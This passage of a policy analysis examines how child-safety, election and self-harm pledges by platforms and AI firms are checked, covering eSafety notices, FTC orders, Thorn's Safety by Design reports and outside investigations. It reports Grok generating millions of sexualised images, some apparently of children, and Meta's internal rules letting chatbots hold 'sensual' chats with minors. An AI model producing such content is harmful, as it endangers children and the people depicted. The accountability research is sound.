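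LinkedIn was unusually frank about its reasons, citing "auditing challenges" and saying that terms such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" were too open to interpretation. This objection has some merit, since vague promises are hard to score fairly. Democracy Reporting International replies that the code's measures are easier to audit than the Digital Services Act because they are more specific and come with indicators. That reply is convincing on media literacy, because it is not difficult to count how often people saw a tool.

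LinkedIn's case against the fact-checking measures is weaker. It said they were out of proportion to its risks, but in its own 2024 risk assessment it had rated election misinformation a high risk. Google said fact-checking measures were not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for Search and YouTube. Google, Microsoft and TikTok gave up the political advertising measures because they ban such ads, although political actors had got around TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections. TikTok said it would keep its remaining fact-checking commitments only if similar services did the same.

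A company that withdraws from a measure may still continue the activity. LinkedIn's risk assessment also described working with external fact-checkers, and TikTok said it would try to keep publishing figures on how it enforces its advertising ban. The counts show what companies were willing to have audited, which may be less than what they do. They also give every measure equal weight, and Democracy Reporting International is itself a signatory that campaigns for a stronger code.

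The European Commission endorsed the conversion on 13 February 2025, and it took effect on 1 July. Joining is still voluntary, but a large platform that stays out now has to show that its own measures work at least as well. The Commission says full adherence may count as an appropriate way to reduce risk under the Act, and that compliance is part of the annual audit. If the auditors find a problem, the platform has a month to act on their recommendations and report back.

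The audits can only cover commitments that a platform has kept on its list, so auditors can no longer examine any fact-checking promise by YouTube under the code. The code had no yearly audit before the conversion, so any comparison with earlier years has to rely on the platforms' own reports. An assessor who compared those reports with the new audits without noticing the dropped commitments could conclude that compliance had improved.

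 The first reports since the conversion cover July to December 2025 and have separate chapters on elections, according to the European Commission.

### Australia's compulsory questions

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can order a service to report on how it meets the government's safety expectations. The Online Safety Act 2021 lets it require these reports once or at regular intervals, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*. AAP reports that a company that doesn't respond risks fines of up to A$825,000 a day.

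In July 2024 eSafety ordered Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp to report every six months for two years on child sexual exploitation and abuse. Three months earlier, Google, Meta and Microsoft had promised in Safety by Design to keep detecting and removing CSAM on their services. Voluntary reports tend to describe the tools a company uses, but eSafety asked which tools each company used on which service, so the answers also showed which services had none.

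The first answers covered the second half of 2024. Apple, Discord, Google and Microsoft did not use hash matching on every part of their services, although it is an old and accurate way to find known abuse images. eSafety's *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge* reports that Apple and YouTube could not say how many user reports of child sexual abuse they had received or how long they took to respond. Apple and Google also gave no figures for their trust and safety staff.

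eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2*, published in February 2026, shows how much a phrase like "we scan for abuse material" can hide. Google used tools to find new abuse images on YouTube, Gemini and suspicious Google Drive accounts, but not on Gmail, Chat, Meet or Messages. Microsoft used them on Xbox but not on OneDrive, Outlook or Teams. Microsoft had also been checking Outlook attachments for known images only when someone sent them from North America, and then extended the check worldwide.

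Asking companies the same questions again shows whether their safety measures last or improve. Discord tried using language analysis to detect sexual extortion but stopped, saying the results were not accurate enough. Snap's moderators cut the median time to deal with a report of possible abuse material from 90 minutes to 11. Google began matching known abuse videos on Gemini in the second half of 2025, more than a year after it signed Safety by Design, according to eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3*. Microsoft introduced a tool to detect live abuse in Teams video calls, the only such tool among the seven remaining companies.

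A few answers also help show whether a measure works. Snap warns teenagers about messages from certain suspicious or unfamiliar accounts. In Australia, 99.64% of those who got a warning still viewed the message, and 0.30% clicked to report or block the sender. These figures are a poor sign, though they don't prove that the warnings failed, because many of the messages may have been harmless. Google received no reports of child sexual exploitation through Google Messages worldwide during the six months. eSafety described Google's reporting form as long and complicated, which is a more likely reason for the lack of reports than an absence of abuse.

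A legal duty to answer doesn't guarantee good answers. In an earlier round, Google gave generic replies to specific questions and received a formal warning. X left some boxes blank, and eSafety issued it an infringement notice for A$610,500 in October 2023. X did not pay and went to court, and eSafety began its own proceedings that December. X also had to correct an answer about whether it detected livestreamed abuse, and blamed the original answer on "an inadvertent error".

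### What the companion-chatbot makers answered

In October 2025 eSafety sent one-off notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, which make AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner). None of the four had signed the Safety by Design pledge in 2024, so they had no shared child safety pledge to report under.

eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that only Character.AI directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. Chub AI did not look for self-harm. Character.AI had 37 people working on trust and safety and Chai had the equivalent of 6.5, while Chub AI and Nomi had nobody dedicated to it. Neither Chai nor Nomi said that it reported child abuse material to the authorities.

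eSafety also asked for the error rate of each detection tool. Chub AI had no figures, Nomi had stopped recording them, and Chai answered with "high", "medium" or "low". Character.AI said it used other measures, including precision and recall. eSafety states that its findings do not comment on whether the tools are effective. Even a compulsory notice, then, mostly established whether a safeguard was in place.

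The notices came before some large changes. Chub AI, which had been telling Australians to use a VPN to reach restricted companions, blocked the country altogether. Character.AI introduced age checks and removed open-ended chat for Australian users under 18. Chai confirmed that it had ended free access as of 8 March 2026, the day before most of Australia's new binding codes on age-restricted material took effect. The notices were therefore probably not the only pressure. eSafety welcomed the changes, but a regulator that questions small companies closely may no longer be able to monitor them if they leave the country.

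### The US orders to chatbot makers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used a similar power in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and Character.AI's parent company to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children, reduce harm and enforce their age limits. Commissioner Holyoak said the FTC would also seek data on how long each age group spends with companion chatbots and how common sexually themed conversations are.

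These answers could fill many gaps in what companies publish about self-harm and child safety, but no findings are public yet. The companies had 45 days to respond, according to Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI 'Companion' Makers on Kids' Safety*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that data was arriving and that he expected to release a report "sometime next year". He said that such studies usually take about five years, and that he had chosen only a few companies so that the report would come out before the industry changed beyond recognition.

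The report may still be of limited use for judging a particular pledge. To protect trade secrets, the FTC usually combines or anonymises what companies tell it, so readers may learn that some chatbot makers don't test for self-harm without learning which ones.

The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, but Ferguson said the answers would help the agency judge whether companies' claims about their products are false. Using the answers this way could eventually matter more than the report, because the FTC can act against deceptive claims even when the underlying promise was voluntary. The agency has separately confirmed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*.

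### Audits under the White House commitment

The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of September 2026 promises independent audits, the strongest kind of evidence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the commitment's four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The controls are meant to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and to stop it from hacking other systems. An independent board committee oversees the internal and external auditors and receives their reports, according to Sina Finance's *白宫人工智能协议* (2026).

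The original text had no dates. In December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027, they are due to have minimum internal standards in place and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the White House announced no means of enforcement.

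As reported, the commitment doesn't mention child abuse material, elections or self-harm. "Model safety" could cover them, but an auditor could do everything the commitment describes without looking at any of a model's replies to users in crisis. The reported terms also don't require anyone to publish the findings. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed both Safety by Design and the Munich accord, are not among the six companies.

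### What exists for each harm

| Kind of verification | Child abuse material | Elections | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Company reports and letters, such as Amazon's | Company statements on the Munich accord | Product announcements and published policies |
| Self-reports collected by a third party | Thorn's progress updates | Reports under the EU code, on disinformation generally | The Mental Health Coalition's ratings, for platforms |
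| Product tests | Possible for text and safeguards, but the law restricts tests with images | Possible with ordinary accounts | Possible, with clinicians to judge replies |
| Leaked or court-disclosed documents | Occasional, such as the Character.AI filing | Occasional at best | Possible through lawsuits, including at least 20 wrongful death cases by MLex's count |
| Answers a regulator compels | eSafety's six-monthly notices | The Commission's powers under the Digital Services Act | eSafety's companion notices; FTC orders, with no findings yet |
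| Independent audit | Safety by Design doesn't require one | Yearly for large platforms in the EU, on the code commitments they kept | No shared pledge requires one |

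## Child safety pledges: reading the companies' progress reports

The Safety by Design signatories promised to share their progress, and Thorn collects most of what they report. It published three quarterly reports on a few small companies and, in October 2025, an annual report covering all eleven signatories from April 2024 to April 2025. These reports show which safeguards the companies claim to have and which ones some admit they lack, but they contain much less about whether the safeguards work.

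### How Thorn collects the answers

Each company could report to Thorn by filling in a survey about what it had done under each of the nine principles, with figures where it had them, or by sending a link to its own transparency report. Some companies did both. Thorn also interviewed some of the companies that answered the survey.

Companies that filled in the survey could let Thorn compare their answers with their promises on all nine principles or only some. Thorn listed whatever was missing under "Not Yet Implemented".

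Thorn says it has not "independently confirmed, investigated or audited" any of this information and does not guarantee that it is accurate or complete. So even the gap analysis only compares what a company says it did with what it said it would do, and Thorn would find no gap if a company wrongly claimed to scan uploads.

### Who answered and who accepted a gap analysis

| Company | Survey | Link to own report | Gap analysis | Main points under "Not Yet Implemented" |
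|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | Yes | No | No analysis |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | No analysis |
| Civitai | Yes | No | All nine principles | Assess models before and after hosting them; protect models known to be able to make CSAM; find "nudify" tools consistently; match files against lists of known CSAM; show warnings in search; add child safety details to model pages; make provenance signals harder to remove |
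| Google | Yes | Yes | No | No analysis |
| Invoke | Yes | No | All nine principles | Detect CSAM in uploads and in users' training data; check generated images; add warnings and a reporting route to the open-source version; make provenance signals harder to remove |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | No analysis |
| Metaphysic | Yes | No | All nine principles | Stress-test models regularly; assess them for abuse before hosting; make provenance signals harder to remove |
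| Microsoft | No | Yes | No | No analysis |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Seven principles | Check outputs; add deterrents to open models; assess older models; check its image supplier's safeguards; add child safety details to model documentation; plan for misuse of agents, code generation and fine-tuning; make provenance signals harder to remove |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | No | No analysis |
| Stability AI | No | Yes | No | No analysis |

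This table lists missing measures only for companies that let Thorn analyze their work, which makes them look worse than the companies that didn't. Civitai has a long list and Google has none because, of the two, only Civitai agreed to the analysis.

With eleven companies and nine principles, Thorn could have made 99 comparisons. It made 34 and found at least one gap in 16 of them. In another seven, it found no gap because the principle did not apply to the company. That leaves at most 11 of the 99 cases in which Thorn compared a company's account with a principle that applied to it and found no gap.

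The quarterly reports had a separate label, "not applicable", for principles that did not fit a company. The annual report uses "no gap" for these too, which is a step backwards. Even "not applicable" can be too generous. Civitai hosts image models made by other people, so it says it has no training data to clean. But its users can upload pictures to train small add-on models on the site, and Civitai found 74 instances of CSAM in those uploads. Thorn recorded the finding under a different principle, so Civitai's entry on training data shows no problem.

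Mistral's analysis leaves out two principles, one on training data and one on keeping harmful tools out of its services and search results.

### What companies said about training data

Anthropic gave the most candid answer of the large developers. Nearly a year after signing, it was still "actively working to set up" hash matching against lists of known CSAM for its training data, though it already used hash matching on images that people upload to its chatbot Claude. It had begun to run a general filter for sexual content over images collected from the web. An assessor would mark the screening item as not in place, and could not have done so from a vaguer answer.

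Google reported filtering its data at several stages with hash matching and classifiers. In 2025 it found "a number of instances of CSAM" in datasets before training and reported them to NCMEC. This is better than a bare claim, because it shows that Google ran the screen and that the screen caught something. But Google didn't give the number of finds or the size of the datasets, so nobody outside can estimate how much got through. Google also said that many of its datasets come from sources with their own protections, such as its search index, from which it removed more than a million web addresses for CSAM in 2024. Those removals also mean that a lot of CSAM had reached the index.

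Meta filters all its datasets except those that people have fully reviewed and those from platforms that meet its standards. Meta checks, among other things, whether a platform publicly says that it looks for and removes CSAM, so part of its screening relies on other companies' self-reports.

OpenAI answered in a single sentence that it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content and reduces the processing of personal data. Elsewhere in the survey, it described at length how it checks users' uploads and named the tools it uses, so it could presumably have said more about training data.

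Mistral removes nudity with its own classifiers and avoids websites known for illegal material. It chose not to disclose how well the classifiers perform. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, reported that its detector for sexual content is about 95% accurate and that its tools for estimating age are less accurate.

Under the principle, companies are also meant to address training data that mixes depictions of children with adult sexual content. Google, Meta, Metaphysic and OpenAI are the four survey respondents that train image or video models. Only Metaphysic described separating the two kinds of content. Thorn concluded in its summary of the year that "more companies need mitigation strategies here", but did not name any companies.

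### Which gaps closed

Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended quarterly reports to every signatory, but only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed. Thorn's Rebecca Portnoff wrote all three rounds of reports. Her *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (2024) set the baseline in July, her October report (2024) added Invoke, and her January report (2025) was the last before the annual one. The table tracks each company's gaps from its first report to the annual report.

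| Company | Closed | Partly closed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai | Scanning generated images; searching the site for copies of models already identified as abusive | Ban on "nudify" tools (wider policy, patchy enforcement); provenance (metadata added, but easy to remove) | Matching against lists of known CSAM; assessing models before hosting; protecting risky models that users download; warnings in search; child safety details on model pages |
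| Invoke | Guidance for customers on reporting abusive models | None | Detecting CSAM in uploads; checking generated images; warnings and reporting in the open-source version; sturdier provenance |
| Metaphysic | None | None | Regular stress-testing; assessing models for abuse; sturdier provenance |

Portnoff also graded each company on each principle, from "not started" to "no current gaps observed". Only one grade changed across the three quarterly reports, when Civitai rose to "no current gaps observed" on protecting its AI products from abuse.

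That improvement is smaller than it looks, because Civitai fixed only one of the two gaps Portnoff had listed under this principle in October. It had not been scanning the images its hosted models generated, and by January it had started. The other gap was that Civitai did not check uploaded images against lists of known CSAM. After Civitai explained that the models it runs do not accept uploaded images, Portnoff moved this gap to the principle on fighting CSAM across a company's platforms, where it is still open. Portnoff also corrected the July report to match, but the original July version (2024) still lists the gap in the old place. The correction is reasonable, although in October Civitai had reported two instances of CSAM "at the inputs", which is odd for models that take no images. An assessor who counted gaps only under this principle would credit Civitai with two improvements instead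 of one.

Civitai did make one improvement, but the evidence that it works is weak. The company put the accuracy of its in-house image detectors at 75% to 80%. People review the images the software flags, which helps with false alarms but not with the images it misses.

The repeated surveys are most useful for showing which promises have been delayed. In July 2024 Civitai hoped to have a trial system for assessing models "later this year". It gave the same estimate in January 2025, and the annual report repeated it that October. Civitai was also seeking a licence for Microsoft's hash-matching tool in July 2024 and, according to the annual report, was still seeking it. Microsoft is also a signatory, but neither company explains the delay in these reports.

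Metaphysic planned to begin regular stress-testing in "early 2025". It reported no progress in October, while it was raising money, and none in January. By April 2025 it had done two trial runs, and its plan still gave the start date as "early 2025". It had also told Thorn in July that it would provide a figure for its research spending, but in October it said it could not disclose one.

### What "100%" and "0" mean

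Metaphysic, Mistral and Civitai each reported auditing 100% of certain datasets, but they did quite different work. At Metaphysic, people review all the footage that studios supply. Civitai combines software with human review of the images users upload for training. Mistral's figure refers to its filter for nudity and other adult content. Thorn notes in a footnote that such a filter may miss features of CSAM, and that exploitation material may contain no nudity. Mistral can therefore filter all of its data without looking specifically for the material it promised to remove.

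The percentage of training data a company reports screening measures only how much data it ran through a filter. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 abuse images and the filter catches 600 of them. The company can truthfully report that it screened 100% of the data, even though 400 abuse images will go into training. Only the filter's recall, the share of abuse images it catches (60% in this example), would reveal the problem.

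The companies' reports on stress-testing also leave out the results. Anthropic reported that it had tested 100% of its models for child safety risks. Google reported that it had written over 19,000 adversarial prompts and, in 2024, evaluated more than 700,000 responses. But it did not report how many of those responses broke its rules, which readers would need to know to judge the models.

Reports of finding no CSAM need even more careful reading. Metaphysic found none in its datasets, which is believable because the footage comes from film studios under contract and staff view all of it. Mistral also reported finding none among the images that users sent to its models. Anthropic found 859 instances in users' uploads between April 2024 and the annual report, and Google found more than 600 in 2024. Mistral may simply have fewer users who upload pictures. But it has replaced Thorn's hash-matching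 service with its own classifiers, whose performance it does not disclose, and these could equally have missed some CSAM.

Invoke, which offers image-generation tools, reported that nobody had tried to upload a model designed to make CSAM. It checks uploads against Thorn's list of such models, so this result covers only models that Thorn already knew about. It also covers only Invoke's hosted service, because the company collects no data from its open-source version. Where Invoke had no detection system, it rightly said that it had no figure instead of reporting zero.

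### Why the number of reports to NCMEC rises

A company that sends more reports to NCMEC may be facing more abuse, detecting more of it, reporting weaker suspicions or counting the same material twice.

By April 2025, Invoke had flagged 3,302 prompts and sent 3,302 reports of AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC. Civitai had flagged 338,292 prompts but sent only 191 reports about images its hosted models had generated. Invoke seems to report every flagged prompt, and it has no system for checking whether the prompt produced an abusive image. Civitai reports an image only after a person confirms that it is CSAM. If Civitai had reported every flagged prompt, it would have sent about 1,770 times as many reports with no change in its users' behavior.

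New detection tools have a similar effect. Invoke had flagged 73 prompts by October 2024 and 2,822 by January 2025. Between those dates, it replaced an outside monitoring tool with its own, which it says errs on the side of false alarms. Over the following months it flagged only another 480. The new tool probably explains much of the jump, though abuse may also have surged that winter.

Civitai's removals of models designed to make CSAM follow the same pattern. Until October 2024, it estimated that it removed five to ten a month. At that rate the total would have been at most 90 by January, but it was 183. By then Civitai had started searching the models already on its site daily, so it was probably finding old ones.

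Double counting can happen within a single report. In January, Civitai listed 178 AI-generated abuse images under the principle on AI products and 178 under the principle on its wider platform. These appear to be the same images, because Thorn (2025) counted 178 reports, not 356, in its web summary for that month. Double counting can also happen across companies when several services find copies of the same file. Google says it helped build a tool that NCMEC uses to filter out duplicates.

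Company-wide totals are little use for judging an AI pledge. Google sent NCMEC more than a million reports in 2024, covering over five million pieces of content, but only about 600 of those pieces were files people had uploaded to its AI products. AI-generated material is still a small share of all CSAM, according to Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026).

Some figures are unreliable. Civitai said in October 2024 that it had blocked more than 400 attempts to upload models designed for abuse since it signed the pledge. The equivalent figure in the later annual report is 380, but a running total cannot fall. Civitai had told Thorn in January that it was changing how it tracked these attempts, so the earlier number may have been a rough estimate.

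Rates would be easier to interpret than totals. In January, Civitai reported that flagged prompts made up 0.027% of all requests, which implies about 935 million requests. The annual report gives the count but not the share. If Civitai published the share every time and said when it had changed its detector, readers could begin to see whether attempts were becoming more common.

### Since the first annual report

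Thorn has moved all its reporting to once a year, for companies "who choose to participate". For Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic, this replaces quarterly reports.

As of May 2026, Thorn's progress page had only the first annual report. On the same schedule, a second would have come out around October 2026. It does not seem to have appeared by early December, although a new report on a nonprofit's website is easy to miss. Without it, readers cannot use this series to check whether companies have kept up the measures they described in 2025.

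Thorn's page listed the same eleven signatories as when Invoke joined. Other companies have drawn on the principles without signing them. *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) says that the approach of the AI video company Runway "closely aligns" with them. That statement describes Runway's own policy and doesn't commit the company to answering Thorn's survey.

Signatories also continue to publish on their own. In November 2026, OpenAI released a tool for detecting CSAM, along with guidance for developers and support for investigators (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). The release may well be useful, but it cannot replace a second set of answers to Thorn's survey.

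### Thorn's reasons and the case against the design

Thorn let companies choose the format of their reports because companies differ in how much staff time they can spare, what they must keep confidential and what they already publish. That flexibility probably helped Thorn get a response from all eleven. A stricter questionnaire might have produced better answers, but from fewer companies.

Thorn describes the progress reports as one part of a three-part strategy. The reports are meant to inform the public and create pressure "where necessary". Work with standards bodies is meant to make it possible for third parties to audit companies, and advice to lawmakers is meant to help them write technically realistic rules.

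The pressure falls on the wrong companies. Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic reported most often and accepted the full gap analysis, so most of the quotable criticism of them comes from their own disclosures. Amazon and Microsoft only provided a link, and a company that wants to avoid embarrassment has good reason to do the same.

In its summary, Thorn also claims more than the figures support. Thorn wrote that companies had blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, and that such results show Safety by Design is effective when companies apply it rigorously. But 99% of the flagged prompts counted in the survey answers came from one website, Civitai. A count of blocked attempts also leaves out the ones that succeeded.

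Thorn's independence is another concern. OpenAI uses Thorn's Safer software and CSAM classifier, Invoke uses Thorn's list of abusive models, and Mistral previously used Safer. OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) also acknowledges that Thorn gave feedback on the company's policy paper. These ties don't show that Thorn was lenient. It published long lists of gaps for both Invoke and Mistral, and few other organisations know enough to ask these questions. But Thorn is poorly placed to be the only examiner of companies it supplies.

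Thorn argues that independent evaluation matters because in-house teams have blind spots. It wants governments and companies to set up partnerships in which people can lawfully test models for CSAM. Meta also cited the legal limits on such testing in its survey answer.

Thorn could fix several of the other problems without auditing the companies. It could print "declined analysis" where a company refused analysis, bring back the "not applicable" label, date every answer, and ask for a rate and an error estimate alongside each count.

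## Child safety pledges: what outside investigators found

The most direct way to check whether an image model can produce CSAM would be to ask for it in many different ways and count how often the model produces it. Researchers can't lawfully do this in Britain, where making or possessing such images is a crime even if they are AI-generated.

Investigators have therefore used evidence they can gather without making images: pictures a product has already posted publicly, leaked company rules, tests of related safety tools, and counts of abuse images found online. Unlike Thorn's progress reports, this evidence doesn't depend on what companies choose to disclose, but much of it relates to the pledges only indirectly.

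### What the law allows

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to get them removed. It is one of the few bodies licensed to search for them, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. But the licence doesn't cover making new images. The IWF's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that testers could commit an offence if an AI product accidentally produced an illegal image.

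Developers face the same problem. Writing as a Home Office minister, Hanson (2025) said in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail. A signatory that reports stress-testing all its models for child safety may therefore not have tested for the output that matters most.

Britain has begun to create a legal route for testing whether a technology can produce illegal sexual images. Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, ministers can authorise people to do this testing and give them a defence against prosecution. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says those authorised could include AI developers and charities such as the IWF.

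That power took effect on 29 June 2026. However, testers can't use the defence until ministers make detailed regulations and Parliament approves them, as Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records. Ministers did not appear to have made any by early December. The regulations can impose fees, set conditions and make it a crime to break them.

Even a working scheme would leave two gaps. The Act allows tests but doesn't require them, as the IWF points out in *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, so a developer could decline. The Act also doesn't require testers to publish what they find, so unless the regulations add that condition, a company could fail an authorised test without telling anyone.

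The communications regulator Ofcom already has its own defence under the Online Safety Act 2023, and it signed an agreement with the IWF in November 2025 on how the charity can help it (Ofcom, 2026). But Ofcom enforces the law and has no duty to check voluntary pledges.

A British defence also gives no protection against prosecution elsewhere, and most Safety by Design signatories are American. The two countries' laws differ, and Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that British courts would not reach the same result as an American court.

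### Sites that host image models

Offenders often start with an ordinary image model and train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Some sell the results. The IWF found an anonymous web page with links to adapted models that reproduce the likenesses of 128 named abuse victims, according to the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

This finding bears on the Safety by Design promises about hosting and removing abusive models. But the factsheet names neither the sites that stored the 128 victims' models nor the developers of the original models, so it isn't evidence against any signatory. It does show why Civitai's count of the models it removed can't measure the wider problem, since an offender whose model is removed from one site can upload it to another.

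When the government published the factsheet in May 2026, these adapted models were still legal in Britain, although the images they produced were not. The new Act makes it an offence to make, possess or supply one, with a maximum sentence of five years, but that part had not taken effect by August. Once it does, an investigator who downloads a suspect model as evidence will need an authorisation or another defence, such as showing that they did so to investigate crime.

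The Act requires less of hosting sites than the pledge does. A site commits no offence if it didn't know that a user had uploaded an abuse model and removes it promptly after finding out. A site that never checks for abuse models could therefore comply with this part of the law while failing to keep the pledge, if it had signed it.

An outsider can still check some of this without accessing a model. For example, an assessor could report a suspicious listing to the site and record how long it stays up. That would test the reporting channel and removal process, but not whether the site finds abusive models on its own.

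### The images Grok made

On 29 December 2025, X released a feature that let users alter photographs of real people with Grok, xAI's AI model. People used it to undress women and children in pictures. Grok posted the results publicly on X, so outsiders could study them without prompting Grok themselves.

The New York Times (2026) analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. It used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to identify which were sexual, then had people check a selection. The Times and a nonprofit, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

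The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. It found that 12,995 of them, about 65%, were sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children. Grok made about 4.6 million images in that period, so the CCDH estimated that about three million were sexualised, including more than 23,000 of children.

The estimate for children is based on only 101 pictures, but that is enough to show the scale. If the sample was random, sampling error alone would put the total between about 19,000 and 28,000. Judging age from a picture adds uncertainty. "Sexualised" is also a broader category than CSAM, so the 23,000 is not a count of illegal images. The sample also doesn't show how often Grok refused, because refused requests produce no pictures.

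X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The standalone Grok app reportedly continued to undress real people after that (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The CCDH's sample ends before either restriction, so it can't show whether they worked. Several countries banned Grok, according to an AFP story carried by SpaceDaily.

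xAI had joined neither Safety by Design nor the White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse. Grok's images were therefore a serious safety failure without being a breach of either shared child safety pledge. Had xAI signed, an assessor could have marked the promise to combat abusive content as not working.

ChatGPT and Gemini normally show a picture only to the person who asked for it, so outsiders can't draw a similar sample from them. xAI looks worse than its competitors partly because its failures happened in public. This case therefore doesn't show that signatories' image tools are safe.

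### Meta's rules for chatbots

Meta, unlike xAI, signed Safety by Design. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out the chatbot behaviour that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child's body as attractive, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules, according to the Reuters story as carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

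Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said Meta prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors, but admitted it had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta declined to share the revised document.

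Stone's defence is hard to accept in full, because too many departments approved the passage for it to be one employee's stray error. An assessor who read only Meta's published policies would have found a ban on sexualising children and marked the measure as in place, but the staff who built the chatbots were working from a document that allowed some sexualisation.

It is less clear whether Meta broke the Safety by Design pledge. The pledge covers grooming messages, and a chatbot that flirts with a child produces something similar, but the drafters were probably thinking of people who use AI to approach children. A fair assessor would record a conflict with Meta's own policy and treat the breach of the shared pledge as arguable.

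The document shows what Meta permitted, not how often its chatbots behaved that way. The Wall Street Journal had already reported, however, that the chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual role play with teenagers.

Meta later changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers and discussions with them about self-harm, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). Without access to the new rules, outsiders can judge the change only by testing the chatbots.

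### Instagram's safety tools for teenagers

Investigators can test many safety tools legally because the tests involve no abuse images. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook director and whistleblower, tested Instagram's safety tools in March 2025. Researchers at Cybersecurity for Democracy, a group at New York University and Northeastern University, worked with him to check the results that June and July. Their findings appeared in September in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), which several child safety groups supported.

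These were Meta's own promises about Instagram, made outside Safety by Design, and most did not concern generative AI. They matter here because they show how often a signatory's announced protections for children work when tested.

The team started with 53 safety items on Meta's website and tested 47, leaving out four that weren't mainly about safety and two for methodological reasons. The testers set up accounts for teenagers, parents and adults who might target a child, keeping the default settings on the teenagers' accounts. They tried each tool as an ordinary user, as a teenager trying to get around it and as an adult trying to reach a teenager, and recorded their screens.

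Each tool got a green, yellow or red rating. Green meant the tool worked fully and was on by default or offered automatically. Yellow meant it worked with limits, for instance because users had to find it and switch it on. Red meant it was no longer available or someone could get around it in under three minutes.

| Tools | Tested | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and conduct | 24 | 5 (21%) | 6 (25%) | 13 (54%) |
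| All other tools | 23 | 3 (13%) | 3 (13%) | 17 (74%) |
| Total | 47 | 8 (17%) | 9 (19%) | 30 (64%) |

The most serious finding was that adults could message teenagers who didn't follow them, which Meta had said they couldn't do. The testers managed this in March, and Meta appears to have fixed it afterwards. But Meta did not delete the test conversations or block the adult accounts involved, and Instagram continued to encourage teenagers to follow adults they didn't know, who could then message them.

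Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts on teen safety (TribLive) and called it "misleading" and "speculative" (San Antonio Observer). Meta didn't address the screen recordings in those replies. The messaging flaw appears to have been fixed, which suggests that at least this finding was right.

The scoring can be criticized, though, for counting nine red tools that seem to have been discontinued. Leaving them out lowers the red share from 64% to 55% (21 of 38). Counting them is reasonable for judging whether Meta's protections lasted, particularly as Meta still listed them without saying they were gone, but it makes the tools a teenager can use today look worse.

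The colours reflect how well a tool was designed as well as whether Meta kept its promise. A tool could do everything Meta had announced and still get a yellow because it was off by default. Meta kept its word on between eight and 17 of the 47 tools, or 17% to 36%, depending on how many of the yellow ones did everything it had announced. The groups behind the report were also campaigning for new laws, although Cybersecurity for Democracy doesn't endorse legislation.

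The testers made no attempt to measure how often teenagers come to harm.

### A second audit, with four platforms

Researchers from the same two universities then ran a larger test, *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, from December 2025 to June 2026. The Heat Initiative, a nonprofit, supported the test, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* Of 86 features on four platforms, 35 worked and 51 (59%) failed. Northeastern Global News reported that nine of the failed features were missing and 34 were broken, and that 12 of the broken ones were also hard to find. The other eight were presumably just hard to find.

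This audit allows a rough comparison between companies that signed Safety by Design and companies that did not. The failure rates come from MobileSyrup.

| Platform | Owner signed Safety by Design? | Features that failed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | No | 50% |
| YouTube | Yes (Google) | 55% |
| Instagram | Yes (Meta) | 66% |
| Snapchat | No | 73% |

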